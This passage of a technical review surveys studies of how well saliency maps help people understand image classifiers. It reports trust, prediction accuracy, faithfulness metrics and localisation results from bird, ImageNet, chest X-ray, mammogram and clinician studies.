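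| Task | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Found the true class among four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Found the model's answer among four | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Participants believed two-thirds of the wrong predictions about birds, nearly as many as of the right ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

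The last two rows suggest another reason. When the model misidentified a bird, people identified the model's answer more than twice as often as the 25% expected from guessing, but they identified the true species no more often than by chance. A faithful map shows what led to the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so it could pass every faithfulness test and still be a poor guide to mistakes.

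Across all the methods, participants still said they would give up explanations only for a more accurate model. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers on new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 online participants to test this. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. The participant then predicted the model's answers for seven new images, without maps, so that a map could not give the answer away.

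The score, called utility, compares people who trained with maps to people who trained without them:

utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

Colin and colleagues combined this ratio across the three rounds. During training, a control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and were made without using the model.

One study used three tasks. In the first, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third used ImageNet images of red foxes and kit foxes, half of which the model had misclassified.

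| Maps seen in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Vanilla gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves. Its users averaged about 82% over the three rounds, against 62% for people without maps. A coarse patch over the snow is enough to reveal that the model relies on it. For the leaves, where the useful details were veins and edges, the three pixel-level methods, but not Grad-CAM, were significantly better than no map. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

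The researchers attribute this to the map showing where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map marks a fox's ears, the user still doesn't know whether the model used their shape, size or colour. The researchers measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked, and found the maps less useful when the regions were more alike. This is a correlation across only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

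Deletion scores didn't predict which maps would help. If anything, the methods with better scores were slightly less useful.

### Kares and colleagues: three ways to rank the same maps

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) measured people's opinions, their performance and seven mathematical metrics in one experiment. The 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology. Each saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, which doesn't use gradients.

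The classifier was a ResNet-50, and participants each assessed it on 12 ImageNet classes. For each class, they saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class's images the network classified correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs the network would get right. At the end, they rated their trust and satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
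|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps | Higher | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | Higher | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Error in estimated accuracy, in points | Lower | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | Lower | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
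| Sparseness | Lower | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Entropy | Lower | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Energy inside the object's box | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

(Monotonicity is the correlation between the map's values and the class probability as pixels are restored. Sparseness and entropy are meant to measure how concise a map is.)

Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods. Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than users of LIME or guided backpropagation. They also judged single photographs better than LIME users, but their lead over guided backpropagation users on this task could be due to chance. Guided backpropagation, however, scored best on four of the seven metrics.

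Its lead may be larger than that. Guided backpropagation maps are mostly zeros, so they should rank as concise, and they do when measured by entropy. But they rank last on sparseness, which suggests that the ranking should have treated higher sparseness values as better.

Kares and colleagues predicted before collecting data that people would prefer guided backpropagation and do best with it, because they expected people to favour edges over patches. They now recommend Grad-CAM when users' understanding matters most, and suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits, where faithfulness matters most. Its use in audits is hard to accept, since guided backpropagation maps stay nearly the same when the last layer is random. Their deletion test also turned pixels black, a method that made a random ranking look as good as the real maps in the breast MRI study.

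Grad-CAM's lead on the tasks is also uncertain, because its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation's maps had none behind them. Everyone could still see the original photograph just above the map. No group worked without maps, so the experiment only compares the maps with each other. Even with Grad-CAM, people misjudged 37% of the single photographs, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

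The team also checked whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps scored well. They did when guided backpropagation and LIME maps were scored by deletion, and when Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps were scored by energy share. For several other metrics, people did worse when the maps scored better. For example, they did worse with steadier Grad-CAM maps. All these associations come from the same 12 classes, so a few classes that were easy or hard for other reasons could have produced them.

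### Chest X-rays and mammograms

In medical imaging, people often use saliency maps to show where disease is. Comparing a map with a radiologist's outline directly tests whether the map locates the disease correctly, but not whether it is faithful to the model.

A 2022 study compared seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, using CheXlocalize, a set of radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and three others drew a second set as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average its overlap (IoU) with the reference outlines was 24% lower than the benchmark radiologists', and its highest-valued point fell inside the outline 29% less often than theirs.

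The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76% lower. The classifier was excellent at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, but Grad-CAM's overlap for them was only 0.16, and its peak fell on the device 36% of the time. Radiologists also disagree, and their highest average overlap with the reference was 0.72, for enlarged hearts. Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

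The maps failed most often on small, elongated or irregular findings. The predicted overlap rose by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding and fell by 0.43 from the least to the most elongated. Grad-CAM's coarse grid would explain much of this, since the software stretched a map of 14 by 14 cells over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested saliency maps on X-rays of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and pneumonia. Their baseline for localisation was the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation data, which did not depend on the patient's own X-ray. They also checked whether each map changed when they randomised the network's weights, and whether two networks of the same design, trained separately, gave similar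 maps. Each cell gives the result for pneumothorax and then for pneumonia. XRAI combines integrated gradients over whole regions.

| Method | Beat the average outline | Changed with random weights | Similar after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | No, no | No, yes | No, no |
| SmoothGrad | No, no | No, yes | No, no |
| Integrated gradients | No, no | No, no | No, no |
| Grad-CAM | No, no | Yes, yes | No, yes |
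| Guided backpropagation | No, no | Yes, yes | No, yes |
| XRAI | Yes, yes | No, no | Yes, yes |

The average outline scored 0.142 for pneumothorax, on a measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1. The best map, from XRAI, scored 0.224, and a network trained on the outlines scored 0.404. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend training a model to find the abnormality if the user wants its location.

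Guided backpropagation passes the randomisation test here because the test was easier. A method passed if its maps from a fully random network resembled the originals less than maps of different patients resembled each other. Passing this test doesn't contradict the method's failure when only the last layer is random. A failure in the retraining column is weaker evidence against a method, because two networks may rely on different features of the image. The researchers add that a classifier may recognise a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it, and much of the tube may lie outside the outline.

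Results on mammograms were similar. In *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024) tested a ResNet-50 on mammograms from 748 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists agreed on boxes around the tumours. Grad-CAM's peak fell in or near a box in 41% of cases, Eigen-CAM's in 35% and Grad-CAM++'s in 30%, differences that were not statistically significant. The scores hardly changed when the team counted only the cancers that the network had detected, so the maps usually peaked away from the tumour even in those cases.

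### Clinicians using the maps

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven clinicians judged saliency maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained that the highlights were too broad or in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrusting it.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, deliberately used a model that did badly on clinical images, getting 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands right. The participants, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, judged each image alone, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and later with the model's diagnosis and confidence. The feedback improved accuracy except when the model was wrong and, among students, when there was an abnormality. Everyone's trust in the model fell during the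 study. Clinicians don't know in advance which of the model's answers are wrong, so the lack of improvement in those cases matters more than the average gain.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without maps and then with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen the images when they read them with the maps, which may explain part of the improvement.

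Some teams also use the maps as a warning. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused beyond the tumour's edges. This works only if heatmaps focus there more often when the prediction is wrong than when it is right.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested a similar idea on 303,768 decisions by each of two models, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, adjusting for that part's size, and added this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence.

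The detector's area under the curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector) never rose by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, the relation between the map and correctness reversed between hospitals, which made the detector worse. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that hospitals should base their monitoring on the model's confidence instead.

### Debugging and reassurance

The evidence supports the use of maps by developers more than by users who want reassurance about a single answer. A developer can look at hundreds of maps, notice that they keep marking the background, and test whether the model relies on it by changing the images or retraining the model. The Grad-CAM paper describes this process for its doctor-or-nurse classifier. If the maps are misleading, the developer loses some time. The husky and wolf experiment shows under controlled conditions that maps can reveal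 this kind of fault, at least when the cue is large and easy to name.

Two studies that included people with machine learning experience don't suggest that expertise alone makes the maps reliable. In the spurious-cue experiments, SmoothGrad maps didn't help people detect faulty models, although about half the participants had trained a model before. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 machine learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM judged 68% of answers correctly, against 77% for the six who saw similar training images, but the groups were very small and no group worked without an explanation.

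A clinician or other user usually has one image and one map, and can't retrain the model. A model can use the right region of an image and still classify it wrongly, so a map centred on a lesion can be falsely reassuring.

Clinicians have their own knowledge, so a highlighted patch might prompt them to look again at something they had missed, which could improve a diagnosis even if the map were unfaithful. The map would then be working as a lesion detector, and the fair comparison would be with a model trained to find lesions. In the study by Arun and colleagues, such a model located lesions better than any of the saliency methods.
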